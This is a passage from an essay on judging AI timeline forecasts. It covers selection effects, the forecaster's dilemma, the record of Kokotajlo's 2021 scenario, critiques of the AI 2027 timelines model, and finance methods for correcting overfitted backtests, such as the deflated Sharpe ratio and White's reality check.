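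The other half of the model, the amount of compute required, is much more uncertain. Saks reports that Cotra's six anchors for it span 17 orders of magnitude. At the growth rate in Cotra's model, developers would meet the highest requirement about 30 years after the lowest. At the measured rate, the gap would still be about 16 years.

Years without transformative AI can rule out only the lowest estimates of the computation it requires. Suppose an anchor has 5% of the weight, and developers pass the amount of computation it specifies without producing transformative AI. Removing that anchor raises each remaining weight by only about a twentieth. Testers will learn much more if transformative AI arrives, because they can look up how much computation it took. But that would be a single measurement of the quantity Cotra was trying to estimate, and it would come too late to help forecast the date.

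## How does choosing among forecasters and models flatter a record?

A reader who credits Cotra with the version of her model that gives 2030 has chosen that version after seeing where the original went wrong. People make similar choices throughout forecasting. The public often hears of a forecaster only after a striking success, whoever checks the record decides which predictions to grade, and a modeller who has tried several specifications (sets of modelling choices) decides which one to publish. Each choice can flatter a record, because the best of several results tends to look good even if nobody has any skill.

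### The best of many guessers

Suppose 1,000 people guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions with even odds. Each person has a 1-in-1,024 chance of getting all ten right. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,000 ≈ 62%

Suppose one of the 1,000 has skill and gets each question right 80% of the time. She has an 11% chance of a perfect score, 110 times a guesser's chance. If we had picked her beforehand and thought she was equally likely to be skilled or guessing, a perfect score would make us 99% sure of her skill. But if a journalist picks someone because they got a perfect score, that person started with only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being the skilled one, and the same ratio raises that to about 10%.

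The same thing happens with average scores. If luck makes the scores of *N* equally skilled forecasters vary along a normal curve, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean for *N* = 10, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. With 125 independent questions and a standard deviation of 0.2 per question, the average Brier score has a standard deviation of 0.018 from luck. The luckiest of 1,000 equally good forecasters would therefore seem to have an advantage of about 0.058, more than the 0.05 that a test of that size can usually detect.

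The expected best score rises slowly with the number of forecasters, reaching only 4.9 standard deviations for a million. An outstanding record can therefore still be evidence of skill when it was picked from a large group, but readers need to know roughly how large the group was.

The top-scoring forecaster will probably do less well next time. If half the variation in scores comes from skill and half from luck, a forecaster who finishes three standard deviations above the mean should average about 1.5 standard deviations above it on the next set of questions.

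### Judging people only on surprises

People often check forecasts only after something dramatic happens. If evaluators look only at catastrophes that occurred, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues call this problem the *forecaster's dilemma* (*Forecaster's Dilemma*, 2015).

Suppose 100 possible AI breakthroughs each have a 10% chance of happening this year. Forecaster A gives each one 10%, forecaster B gives each one 90%, and ten of them happen. On those ten, A's average Brier score is 0.81 and B's is 0.01, where lower is better. On all 100, A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.73. Someone who checks only the breakthroughs that happened would therefore think B is the better forecaster, even though A is perfectly calibrated and B greatly overestimates the chances. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by outcome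 is enough to create this kind of bias.

In the XPT, the four AI outcomes on which the domain experts beat the superforecasters had all happened, so the comparison would have favoured anyone who gave higher probabilities. A fair test would score every resolved AI question, including those about things that didn't happen. Evaluators can still focus on dramatic possibilities, as long as they list them in advance and score every forecast.

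Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found that people who correctly predict a rare event may be worse forecasters than average. Their paper, *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), combines a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. The professional data were years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, according to Denrell's *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013). The forecasters closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. Those whose contrarian forecasts had proved right once or twice gained a reputation as sages, although they were wrong more often than right.

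According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme calls. For example, suppose inflation differs from its usual level by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. Two forecasters each see an indicator that equals this difference plus an error with the same standard deviation. Half the indicator's variance is noise, so the best forecast of the difference is half the indicator's value. The careful forecaster uses that, while the hasty one forecasts the full value and has twice the average squared error.

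In one year, inflation is 2.4 points above its usual level. The hasty forecaster had a 66% chance of forecasting a rise of more than two points, and the careful one had about a 5% chance. Someone who predicted the surge is therefore much more likely to be the worse forecaster. Over many years, about four in five of the hasty forecaster's warnings of such a surge would be false alarms.

This evidence may not carry over fully to AI. Inflation usually stays close to what most people expect, whereas AI has repeatedly advanced faster than most people expected, so contrarians may have been more accurate about AI. But we can't tell from one bold success whether they were, so it helps to look at a forecaster's misses too.

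### Testing "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo became well known partly because of an essay he published in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT came out. In *What 2026 looks like*, he described 2022, then described 2023 assuming his account of 2022 was true, and so on up to 2026. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly. In April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* introduced him with the words "He got it all right", then immediately listed some things he had got wrong.

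| Prediction | Year in the essay | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Companies train models to be engaging chatbots | 2022 | ChatGPT came out in late 2022 |
| AI revenue can repay training costs within about a year | 2023 | Broadly right |
| The US uses export controls in a contest with China over chips | 2024 | Controls began in late 2022 |
| The chip shortage eases as new factories open | 2024 | The shortage got worse |
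| AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts | 2025 | An AI did this in 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI |
| Developers focus on making models run longer before answering | 2025 | Broadly right |
| AI propaganda helps split the internet into ideological territories | 2024–2026 | Much less than he predicted |
| AI assistants become useful for serious work | 2026 | Right |

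In *evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025), a LessWrong user graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. By the yearly counts, 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong. The share that was fully right fell from 7 of 9 in 2022 to 5 of 10 in 2023 and 7 of 16 in 2024.

The grader spent about an hour on this, relied mostly on intuition, and had to decide what counted as a prediction, including "The hype is building" as one. An AI model that searched the same text found two predictions the grader had missed, one of which contained the word "predict". Graders also disagree about the results. The grader listed the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the essay's most impressive predictions, but in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) told Kokotajlo that some bigger models had appeared that year.

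A result of 19 out of 35 is more impressive if the predictions seemed unlikely in 2021, but the essay gave no probabilities. The table below uses three average probabilities that an informed reader might have given at the time. For each, it shows how many standard deviations 19 is above the expected number, both if the outcomes were independent and if each pair had a modest correlation of 0.1.

| Average probability | Expected number right | Independent | Correlation of 0.1 |
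|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 10.5 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 7 | 5.1 | 2.4 |

At 30% with correlated outcomes, Kokotajlo did about as well as we would expect from the luckiest of ten guessers. At 20%, he did about as well as the luckiest of 100.

It is hard to say how many people he was competing with. He wrote the essay for a workshop he organised with the researcher Katja Grace, and *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* lists only a few related posts. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) mentions two small workshops, has no systematic method for choosing scenarios, and lists only some of the resulting stories. That suggests he had few direct rivals, but many more people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and any of them could have become famous for being right.

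Still, selection weakens the evidence from a detailed record less than the evidence from a single correct call. If *N* people guess, the chance that at least one succeeds by luck is at most *N* times the chance for one person, while each additional independent prediction makes success by luck much less likely. Someone who guesses on ten independent predictions, each with a 20% chance of being right, has about a 1-in-10-million chance of getting them all right. Even among 10,000 guessers, the chance that anyone does so is about 1 in 1,000.

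Kokotajlo's predictions were not independent, because each year of his story builds on the one before. He told Collier that he had foreseen the move from text predictors to text generators, then to models that write out their reasoning, and then to agents. If an informed reader had given each of these three steps a 30% chance of happening on time, assuming the earlier ones had, the chance of all three would be 2.7%. With those odds, the chance that at least one person got all three right would be 24% among ten people guessing and 94% among 100. Kokotajlo also described each step as the obvious next one, which suggests that 30% may be too low, but said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

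I think the essay is decent evidence that Kokotajlo understood where language models were heading. It is weaker evidence about his timelines, because he published only the part of the story before AI's most dramatic effects. In a later note, he explained that AI took over the world in his unfinished draft for 2027. He had found this part hard to write and wanted to publish the rest first. His median for advanced AI was then about 2029, but he suspected that many readers who expected it to take more than twenty years had found the published part about right. If so, its success doesn't favour his timeline over theirs.

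His later record is useful because it comes after the success that drew attention to him. He finished 41st of 413 in the AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred that year. These results are respectable but less striking than the essay's.

When Collier asked how much his 2021 essay should change her mind about *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He thought *AI 2027* might be easier to get right because it looked fewer years ahead, but harder because it has AI going through more major changes. In the essay, he invites anyone who uses his errors against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story of their own from 2021. This is a fair way to compare scenario writers, but it excludes people who made short forecasts or thought detailed stories were a bad idea.

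### Counting the failures too

Selection can also make forecasters look worse than they are. People like to collect failed predictions about AI, and bold public claims are easy to find. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%. By contrast, the median respondent in the AI Digest's survey came close to the results on several benchmarks.

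The same problem affects older forecasts. Several well-known predictions from before 1980 gave dates for human-level AI that have since passed, but most of Michie's audience in 1972 expected to wait at least fifty years. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses five cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts. Readers can learn from case studies like these how a forecaster reasoned, but they can't infer from famous predictions how accurate forecasters usually are.

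*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was an early attempt to count all AI timeline predictions. It used a database of 95 predictions, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had commissioned two people to collect, according to AI Impacts (2015). The most common prediction was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. That isn't a mistake in itself, because if the chance of arrival is the same every year, the median date always stays equally far away.

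Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*) traced this result to a spreadsheet mistake, and both authors agreed. Their collection of predictions therefore doesn't show that experts know no more than anyone else.

Even this count is incomplete, because it covers only public predictions that someone later found. It also appears to treat Michie's whole survey as a single prediction. But a rough count helps readers judge a future success. Suppose 95 people chose dates spread evenly over a century. If AI arrived in any year not close to the start or end of that century, about five of them would be within two years of the right date, even if all 95 had guessed.

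### Choosing a curve

Even a lone modeller can benefit from selection, by trying several curves and publishing the one that looks best. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* is a useful case because its authors published their code and paid people to find mistakes. It forecasts the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply.

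One version of the model starts from METR's 80% time horizon, which it puts at 15 minutes in early 2025, and extends it until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. The authors gave a 45% chance to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the last, then:

Time for *n* doublings = *T*(1 − *rⁿ*) / (1 − *r*)

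Time for infinitely many doublings = *T* / (1 − *r*)

With *T* = 4.5 and *r* = 0.9, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, even before the model allows for AI speeding up research.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticised this choice because the 45 months do not depend on the starting time horizon. The answer would be the same if AI could only do tasks that take people a nanosecond. The AI 2027 team replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because doublings should get easier as AI becomes more capable. This answers the nanosecond example, but the date still depends heavily on *r*, which the original model fixed at 0.9 with no uncertainty.

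METR's data didn't show which curve was right either. titotal fitted the superexponential curve and another accelerating curve, each with three adjustable parameters, to the 11 data points. The two curves fitted about equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, without endorsing any of them, to show how different stories lead to different dates. The last two columns show when each curve reaches the time horizons that two of the model's authors thought a superhuman coder would need.

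| Curve | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster growth of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth stops at ten hours | never | never |

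The mid-2026 dates have passed without a superhuman coder, but several of the other curves are still plausible. A modeller who wanted an early date could have chosen and defended a faster curve, and a sceptic could have chosen a slower one.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) rejected most of the criticism but accepted that the model contained mistakes. Its authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing one bug that titotal had found moved the median date later by nine months. Together, all the corrections and improvements moved Eli Lifland's version of the time-horizon forecast from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

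The authors defended superexponential growth and said they should have given it more than 45%. They argue that if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity. That is a good argument that growth must speed up at some point if such an AI arrives. It doesn't show when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, and the model needs both to produce a date.

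Lifland tried to estimate *r* without looking at how his answers would affect the forecast. He compared how hard it would be for AI to progress from one-hour to four-hour tasks, from one-week to four-week tasks, and from one-year to four-year tasks. One pair of comparisons implied *r* = 0.93 and another implied 0.7. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months with the first value and after 15 months with the second. Lifland settled on a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted the past poorly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends. Making the estimates before looking at the results was a good precaution, but it protected him less once he used the results to choose between them.

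The model's fit to past data is also weaker evidence than it looks. titotal ran the original version backwards and found that its superexponential curve didn't match earlier AI models. After the authors fixed a bug, it matched much better. They say this was partly luck, because they hadn't tested the curve this way before publication. In one way that makes the fit more convincing, since they couldn't have chosen the curve to produce it. But people are more likely to look for bugs when a model fits badly, so bugs that improve the fit are more likely to survive.

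Judgement can also improve on a fitted curve. Another version of the model used RE-Bench, the machine-learning research test, on which the reference solutions score 1. titotal showed that an unrestricted curve fitted to the early results implied that AI had almost reached its maximum score, although titotal didn't believe this. The authors assumed a maximum of 2 instead. The best AI score had reached 1.13 by the end of 2025, so they were right to reject the unrestricted curve. However, the dates they entered into the model came from their own judgement, not directly from the fitted curve, and their original write-up did not make this clear.

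### Many parameters, one published version

The *AI 2027* model has many parameters. The authors gave most of them a range instead of a single value, and the program ran the forecast thousands of times with different values. The results show how much the date varies within one specification, but not how many other specifications the authors tried or how different the dates would have been. The many parameters therefore make the model look more open about uncertainty than it is.

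Suppose a modeller tries 20 equally poor specifications and publishes the one that best fits some test data. If their scores vary independently by luck, the winner will score on average about 1.9 standard deviations better than a typical one. Giving ranges for all the winner's parameters won't reveal the other 19 specifications. By contrast, someone who writes down one specification with 14 parameters and never changes it hasn't selected among versions, although 14 parameters may be far too many for the data.

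A long list of parameters shows how much freedom the modeller had. If each of 14 choices has two reasonable options, there are 16,384 possible versions of the model. A modeller who adjusts a few choices after seeing the resulting date is selecting among those versions, even without trying them all.

The choice of *r* shows how much this can matter. A reader who tried the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model reported that setting *r* to 1, so that doublings don't become easier, delays the automated coder until 2042, while Lifland's median at the time was early 2032. Readers can change *r* in the online model to see how sensitive the date is, but the model doesn't show which settings the authors tried and rejected.

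In their reply, the authors say they "tried out various other functions" for superexponential growth and found none that was both better and comparably simple. They don't say how many they tried or what dates those functions gave. Formal corrections for repeated trials need that information, which a modeller could provide by logging every specification, the date it produced and the reason for rejecting it.

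## Which validation methods from finance carry over?

*AI 2027* presents one of the various growth curves that were tried. People who design trading strategies choose from far more candidates. They have a single history of prices, and a computer can test thousands of trading rules on it in a few minutes. They usually report the best rule without saying how many others they tried. Finance researchers have developed several corrections for this.

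Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2015), in *Online tools for demonstration of backtest overfitting*, show how misleading the best of many trading rules can be. Their program generates random prices, which nobody can predict, then tries every combination of four settings: when in the month to trade, how long to hold, how large a loss to accept, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. In one example with about 20,000 combinations, the best rule had a *Sharpe ratio* of 1.59 but lost money on the next stretch of random prices. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those returns, and investors usually quote it on a yearly scale. For the S&P 500 share index it was 0.38 from 1996 to 2014, according to Aparicio and López de Prado's *How hard is it to pick the right model?*

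Real strategies also do much worse after their backtests. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell et al., 2016) studied 888 strategies that users had written on the trading platform Quantopian, each with at least six months of later results. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Noise explains some of this weak link, since luck alone typically moves an annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of data by about 1.4. More tellingly, the gap between backtest and later performance was larger for strategies that users had backtested more. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2016) examined 215 strategies that firms had sold to investors. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio fell by 73% between the backtest and live trading.

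### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct a reported Sharpe ratio for two things that inflate it: choosing the best of many trials, and returns that don't follow a normal distribution. The calculation starts with how far luck moves a Sharpe ratio *SR* estimated from *T* returns:

Standard error = √[(1 − γ₃*SR* + ¼(γ₄ − 1)*SR*²) / (*T* − 1)]

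Here γ₃ is the skewness of the returns, which is negative if very large losses are more common than very large gains. γ₄ is their kurtosis, which measures how common extreme returns are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. For normal returns and a small *SR*, the standard error is roughly 1/√*T*.

Negative skewness increases the error in an estimated Sharpe ratio. For example, a fund that sells insurance against market crashes earns a little most months and occasionally loses a lot. If its record includes no crash, the average return looks too high and the standard deviation too low, and both errors raise the Sharpe ratio. High kurtosis also increases the error because a few extreme months largely determine the standard deviation.

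*The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) gives the example of a fund with 24 monthly returns and a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.458, or 1.59 a year. If the returns were normally distributed, the standard error would be 0.22 and we could be 98% confident that the true ratio was above zero. But this fund's returns have a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10.2, which raise the standard error to 0.34 and lower the confidence to 91%. A third year of similar returns would raise the confidence above 95% again.

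The other correction replaces zero with a harder benchmark, the best ratio that *N* strategies without skill would be expected to produce:

*SR*₀ = *v* × [0.42 *Z*⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + 0.58 *Z*⁻¹(1 − 1/(*eN*))]

In this formula, *v* is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials, *e* is 2.718, and *Z*⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The bracket approximates the expected best of *N* draws from that curve. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then:

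*DSR* = *Z*[(*SR* − *SR*₀) / standard error]

*Z* converts the result back into a probability, and a common pass mark is 95%. Suppose the manager of the fund above had tried 45 independent versions and reported the best. Luck makes 24-month ratios vary with a standard deviation of about 1/√24, or 0.204, and the best of 45 should be about 2.24 standard deviations above zero. *SR*₀ is therefore 0.456, almost exactly what the fund achieved, and the deflated ratio is about 50%. This means that the result is about as good as the best of 45 unskilled attempts would be, not that the manager has an even chance of being skilled. For the rule that Bailey and colleagues found in random prices, the deflated ratio was 37%.

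### The probability of backtest overfitting

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) instead tests the *procedure* for choosing a strategy. It divides the record into an even number of blocks, uses half of them to choose the best strategy, and checks how that strategy ranks on the other half. It repeats this for every possible way of splitting the blocks in half. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the chosen strategy does worse than the median on the other half.

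Suppose a researcher has tried three rules, whose profits in four periods were:

| Rule | Period A | Period B | Period C | Period D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

In periods A and B, rule 1 made the most, with 9. In C and D it made 1, the least of the three rules. There are six ways to choose two periods out of four, and in five of them the rule that made the most in the chosen periods made the least in the other two. The estimated probability of overfitting is therefore 5/6, or 83%. Rule 1 accounts for three of these five cases. It made almost all its profit in period A, so it made the most in all three pairs that include A, and each time it made the least in the other two periods.

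Three rules are far too few for a real test. Bailey and colleagues suggest using many more than ten strategies and 16 blocks, which can be split in 12,870 ways. One overfitted example in their paper scored 74%, while a real investment strategy scored about 4%, just under the 5% they mention as a customary limit.

The method makes few assumptions about the strategies, but the researcher has to supply the results of every version she tried. If she leaves out the failures, the median rises and the winner may look more or less overfitted than it is. The blocks also need to be interchangeable, because half of the tests choose a strategy on later data and check it on earlier data.

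### How long the backtest needs to be

The number of trials also determines how much history a backtest needs. With *y* years of data, the yearly Sharpe ratio of a strategy without skill varies with a standard deviation of about 1/√*y*. If *E* is the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws, the best of *N* such strategies should have a ratio of about *E*/√*y*. Setting this equal to a target ratio *R* gives the *minimum backtest length*:

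*y* = (*E*/*R*)²

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate how many independent trials a researcher can run before they should expect to find a Sharpe ratio of 1 by luck alone. The limit is seven trials with two years of data and 45 with five years. More trials require a longer history, but meeting the minimum length doesn't prove skill, because at that length the best unskilled strategy still reaches a ratio of 1 on average.

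The required record length grows slowly with the number of trials, reaching about 10.6 years for 1,000. It is much more sensitive to the size of the advantage. López de Prado calculates how long a single strategy's record must be to show that its Sharpe ratio exceeds a benchmark. For one hedge-fund index with a ratio of 0.506, it would take more than 77,000 years to show with 95% confidence that the ratio was above 0.5.

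### What AI timelines can supply

These methods need realised outcomes, roughly independent observations and a known number of trials. Estimating the probability of backtest overfitting also requires interchangeable periods. The table compares a trading strategy with a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive and with a tournament on near-term AI progress.

| What the methods need | Trading strategy | Arrival date | Near-term tournament |
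|---|---|---|---|
| Realised outcomes | Often thousands of returns | None | Dozens of resolved questions |
| Number of trials | Known if the researcher kept a log | Rarely disclosed | Known if the organiser records every entrant |
| Independent observations | Roughly, for many strategies | No observations | Only between clusters of questions |
| Interchangeable periods | Roughly, if markets behave similarly | No | Not if the pace of progress changes |

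The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects an observed performance for luck and selection, so it can't yet be applied to forecasts of the arrival date itself, which have no outcomes. A forecast that transformative AI will arrive in 2032 has no performance to correct, even if we know that the forecaster tried exactly 20 models.

An analyst could instead apply the methods to how well a trend fits past data, but this provides only a few observations, and they are correlated. López de Prado argues that the standard-error formula still works when returns are correlated over time, as long as the process behind them stays the same. This is too optimistic when each observation strongly resembles the last. If neighbouring observations have a correlation of ρ, and the correlation decays geometrically with distance, the variance of their average is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times what the usual formula gives. At ρ =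 0.5 that factor is three, so 30 observations are worth about ten independent ones.

The periods aren't interchangeable either. If AI progress sped up in 2024, a curve chosen on data from 2024 to 2026 might predict future progress well but fit 2019 to 2021 badly. The split-half test would count the bad fit as overfitting, although the real cause is the change in pace. A curve chosen on the early data would also fit the later data badly, and the test couldn't show which failure mattered for a forecast made today.

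### The Deflated Capability Forecast

Saks recognises these obstacles, and his self-published book *The Validation Crisis* is the fullest attempt to get around them. He takes a published forecast, widens its interval to reflect how much searching probably went into it, and calls the result a Deflated Capability Forecast. It is a judgement of how much confidence the original method supports, not a better estimate of the date.

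He has to replace several parts of the financial formulas. He calls the arrival of AGI "a single unrealized observation", so he looks for smaller things to score, such as whether benchmark scores passed certain thresholds. For trend extrapolations, he proposes an equivalent of the Sharpe ratio based on how far measured growth departs from the fitted rate. For probability forecasts, he uses the Brier score. These choices are sensible, but they don't score the predicted arrival date itself.

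Saks also replaces the standard-error formula, because he expects AI data to be correlated over time. He uses a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by building many alternative histories from the real one. His version joins runs of consecutive observations, which preserves the correlation between neighbouring values. He decided in advance to trust the method only if it worked with 30 or fewer observations at every level of correlation he tested.

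It didn't. After a redesign he had planned in case of failure, the method needed 20 observations at a correlation of 0.3, 50 at 0.5, and more than 60 at 0.7. With fewer, it underestimated the variance, which would make a forecast look more reliable than it was. The forecasts he studies have only a few years of history. Using the factor above, 50 observations at a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and 60 at 0.7 to about 11. Reusing the same observations can't add the missing information. Saks says much the same, and labels the estimates that depend on this method "speculative".

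He then needs the number of trials, which forecasters seldom report. His lower limit is the number of variants the forecaster disclosed. He estimates the upper limit from indirect signs of how much searching the wider research community did, such as citations, publication rates and computing budgets. For Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, the range is about 7 to 189 trials.

The width of that range is less damaging than it seems, because the expected best of 189 draws is only about twice the expected best of seven. A bigger problem is that the range doesn't measure what the correction needs, which is the number of versions the published one was chosen from. A large computing budget or many citations may show that a field is active, but neither shows how many versions Aschenbrenner considered.

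METR tested how its trend changed under 10,000 combinations of modelling choices and published the resulting spread. Counting these as 10,000 trials would penalize METR more than a forecaster who disclosed nothing, even though METR wasn't searching for the most impressive result. Saks's rules flag the count as an anomaly and withhold the estimate. This avoids the absurd penalty but leaves the most transparent forecast without a score.

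Saks's version of the overfitting probability is the chance that the forecast that looked best at one date does worse than its rivals on the data that arrives next. This avoids the problem of choosing on later data and testing on earlier data. However, the values he has calculated so far are only baselines for forecasters with no skill, and they depend only on the assumed number of trials, not on real-world outcomes. For example, Cotra's 2020 forecast gets 0.486 because he estimates about 35 trials for it, and 17/35 is 0.486. Saks labels the numbers as baselines, but a reader who saw only the table could easily mistake them for results.

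### What a factor of 1.285 means

Saks expected the interval for Aschenbrenner's forecast to become at least 2.3 times as wide, but it became only 1.285 times as wide. Because Saks had registered his prediction in advance, he couldn't quietly replace it with a more accurate one.

The failure is weak evidence about whether the method works. If Saks would have accepted 1.285, 2.3 or 5 as a correct calculation, the exercise tested only his intuition about the formula. Testing the formula itself would require comparing the widened intervals with outcomes.

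The factor is also hard to interpret because Aschenbrenner didn't publish an interval, saying only that his error bars were very large. Saks had to derive an interval from the essay's central estimate and the ranges of its inputs, and a different derivation would have given him a different interval to widen.

One could give the factor a clear meaning by tying it to how often intervals contain the truth. If forecast errors are normally distributed around zero, 95% intervals that should be 1.285 times as wide currently contain about 87% of outcomes, and those that should be 2.3 times as wide contain only about 61%. About ten independent resolved intervals would usually be enough to tell 61% from 95%, but telling 87% from 95% would take roughly 85 intervals. Nobody has even one resolved interval for transformative AI, so the factor of 1.285 can't have this meaning yet.

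Picking the best backtest inflates an investor's reported performance, so the correction should lower it, but picking a curve can make a forecast date too early, too late or about right. The modeller's choice has probably made the curve's fit to past data look too good, which is a reason for a wider interval, but widening the interval doesn't correct a badly chosen central date. Fitting different years of METR's data gave dates for a working-year time horizon that differed by two and a half years. Publishing that spread is more informative than multiplying the width of the interval around any one of those dates.

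Saks is probably right that many published intervals are too narrow. His formulas don't yet show by how much.

### Testing the winner of a tournament

The financial methods work better for tournaments, because an organiser can record every entrant and wait for the questions to resolve. Dividing a forecaster's average advantage over a baseline by the standard deviation of that advantage across questions gives a ratio with the same form as a Sharpe ratio. For example, an average advantage of 0.05 in Brier score with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a ratio of 0.25. Over 125 independent questions, that ratio is about as much evidence as two years of returns from a fund with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.

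The deflated ratio can then correct for picking the winner. If we had chosen this forecaster beforehand, we could be more than 99% confident that her advantage was real, assuming normally distributed score differences. But if she is the best of 100 unrelated entrants, we would expect luck alone to produce a ratio of about 0.23, and her deflated ratio is only about 60%.

Minimum backtest length carries over in the same way. The table shows how much evidence is needed before we should no longer expect the best of several unskilled, unrelated entrants to reach the target.

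| Strategies or entrants | Years of returns, for a Sharpe ratio of 1 | Independent questions, for an advantage of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.9 | 31 |
| 45 | 5.0 | 80 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 102 |
| 1,000 | 10.6 | 170 |

Existing AI surveys are far below these numbers. The AI Digest ranked 413 people on their forecasts for 2025. If their scores had been independent and there had been ten independent questions, luck alone would have put the winner almost a full standard deviation per question ahead of the average. But the respondents had read much of the same news, so their scores were probably less independent than this.

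The problem of skewness carries over too. Suppose an event has a 95% chance of happening each year. Forecaster A says 95% and forecaster B says 99%. When the event happens, B's Brier score is better by 0.0024. When it doesn't, hers is worse by 0.078. B is the worse forecaster on average, but she has a 51% chance of being ahead after 13 years because the event has happened every year. If the event is "transformative AI doesn't arrive this year", B is a sceptic whose record looks excellent until the year it arrives. Her record resembles that of the fund that sells crash insurance, and a formula that assumes normal returns would overrate both.

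### The reality check and the model confidence set

Entrants in a real tournament are related, and nobody knows how many independent ones they are worth. The economist Halbert White's *reality check*, published in 2000, avoids having to estimate that number. It tests whether the best entrant beats a baseline by more than luck would allow:

1. For every entrant and question, calculate how much better the entrant scored than the baseline.
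2. Average these differences for each entrant and note the largest average.
3. Subtract each entrant's own average from all of their differences, so that nobody has an advantage.
4. Draw a random set of questions, with some repeated and others left out, and note the best entrant's new average. Repeat this thousands of times.
5. Count how often the best average in these artificial tournaments is at least as large as the real winner's.

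If that happens less than 5% of the time, the winner passes. Because each random draw uses the same questions for everyone, the test accounts for how similar the entrants are. Again assume 125 independent questions and a standard deviation of 0.2. A single entrant would need an advantage of about 0.029 to pass, and the best of 100 unrelated entrants would need about 0.059. If the 100 entrants were near copies of one another, the threshold would fall to almost 0.029, without anyone having to decide how many of them to count.

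The tournament still needs many questions, and an organiser should redraw related questions as whole clusters. If 200 questions all depend on the same year of AI progress, redrawing them one at a time would make the winner's lead look far too secure. With only a few clusters, the artificial tournaments would be too similar to the real one to show much about luck. Poor entrants can also make a good forecaster harder to detect, because each one adds another chance of a lucky winner.

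The *model confidence set*, which Peter Hansen and colleagues introduced in 2011, doesn't need a baseline. It starts with every entrant and tests whether they could all be equally good. If the test rejects that, the worst entrant is removed and the rest are tested again, until the test no longer detects a difference among those left. With enough data, the final set should contain the best entrant about 95% of the time.

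A set can contain nearly everyone, and for AI forecasts it often would. That result would still be useful, because it would stop readers from treating first place as proof of being the best. But Aparicio and López de Prado are sceptical about using the method to choose trading strategies. In their simulations it wasn't robust to multiple testing, and it needed a signal strength that real strategies rarely have. However, they simulated unrelated strategies, and they note that the method needs less data when results are correlated. Forecasters who answer the same questions usually do well or badly together, so comparing them may take less data. One version of the test gave inconsistent results in the simulations, and the test's inventors have since advised against using it, so an organiser should choose a version before seeing the scores.

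Neither method can separate two people who give the same forecasts for next year's benchmarks but expect transformative AI 20 years apart.

### Disclosing the number of trials

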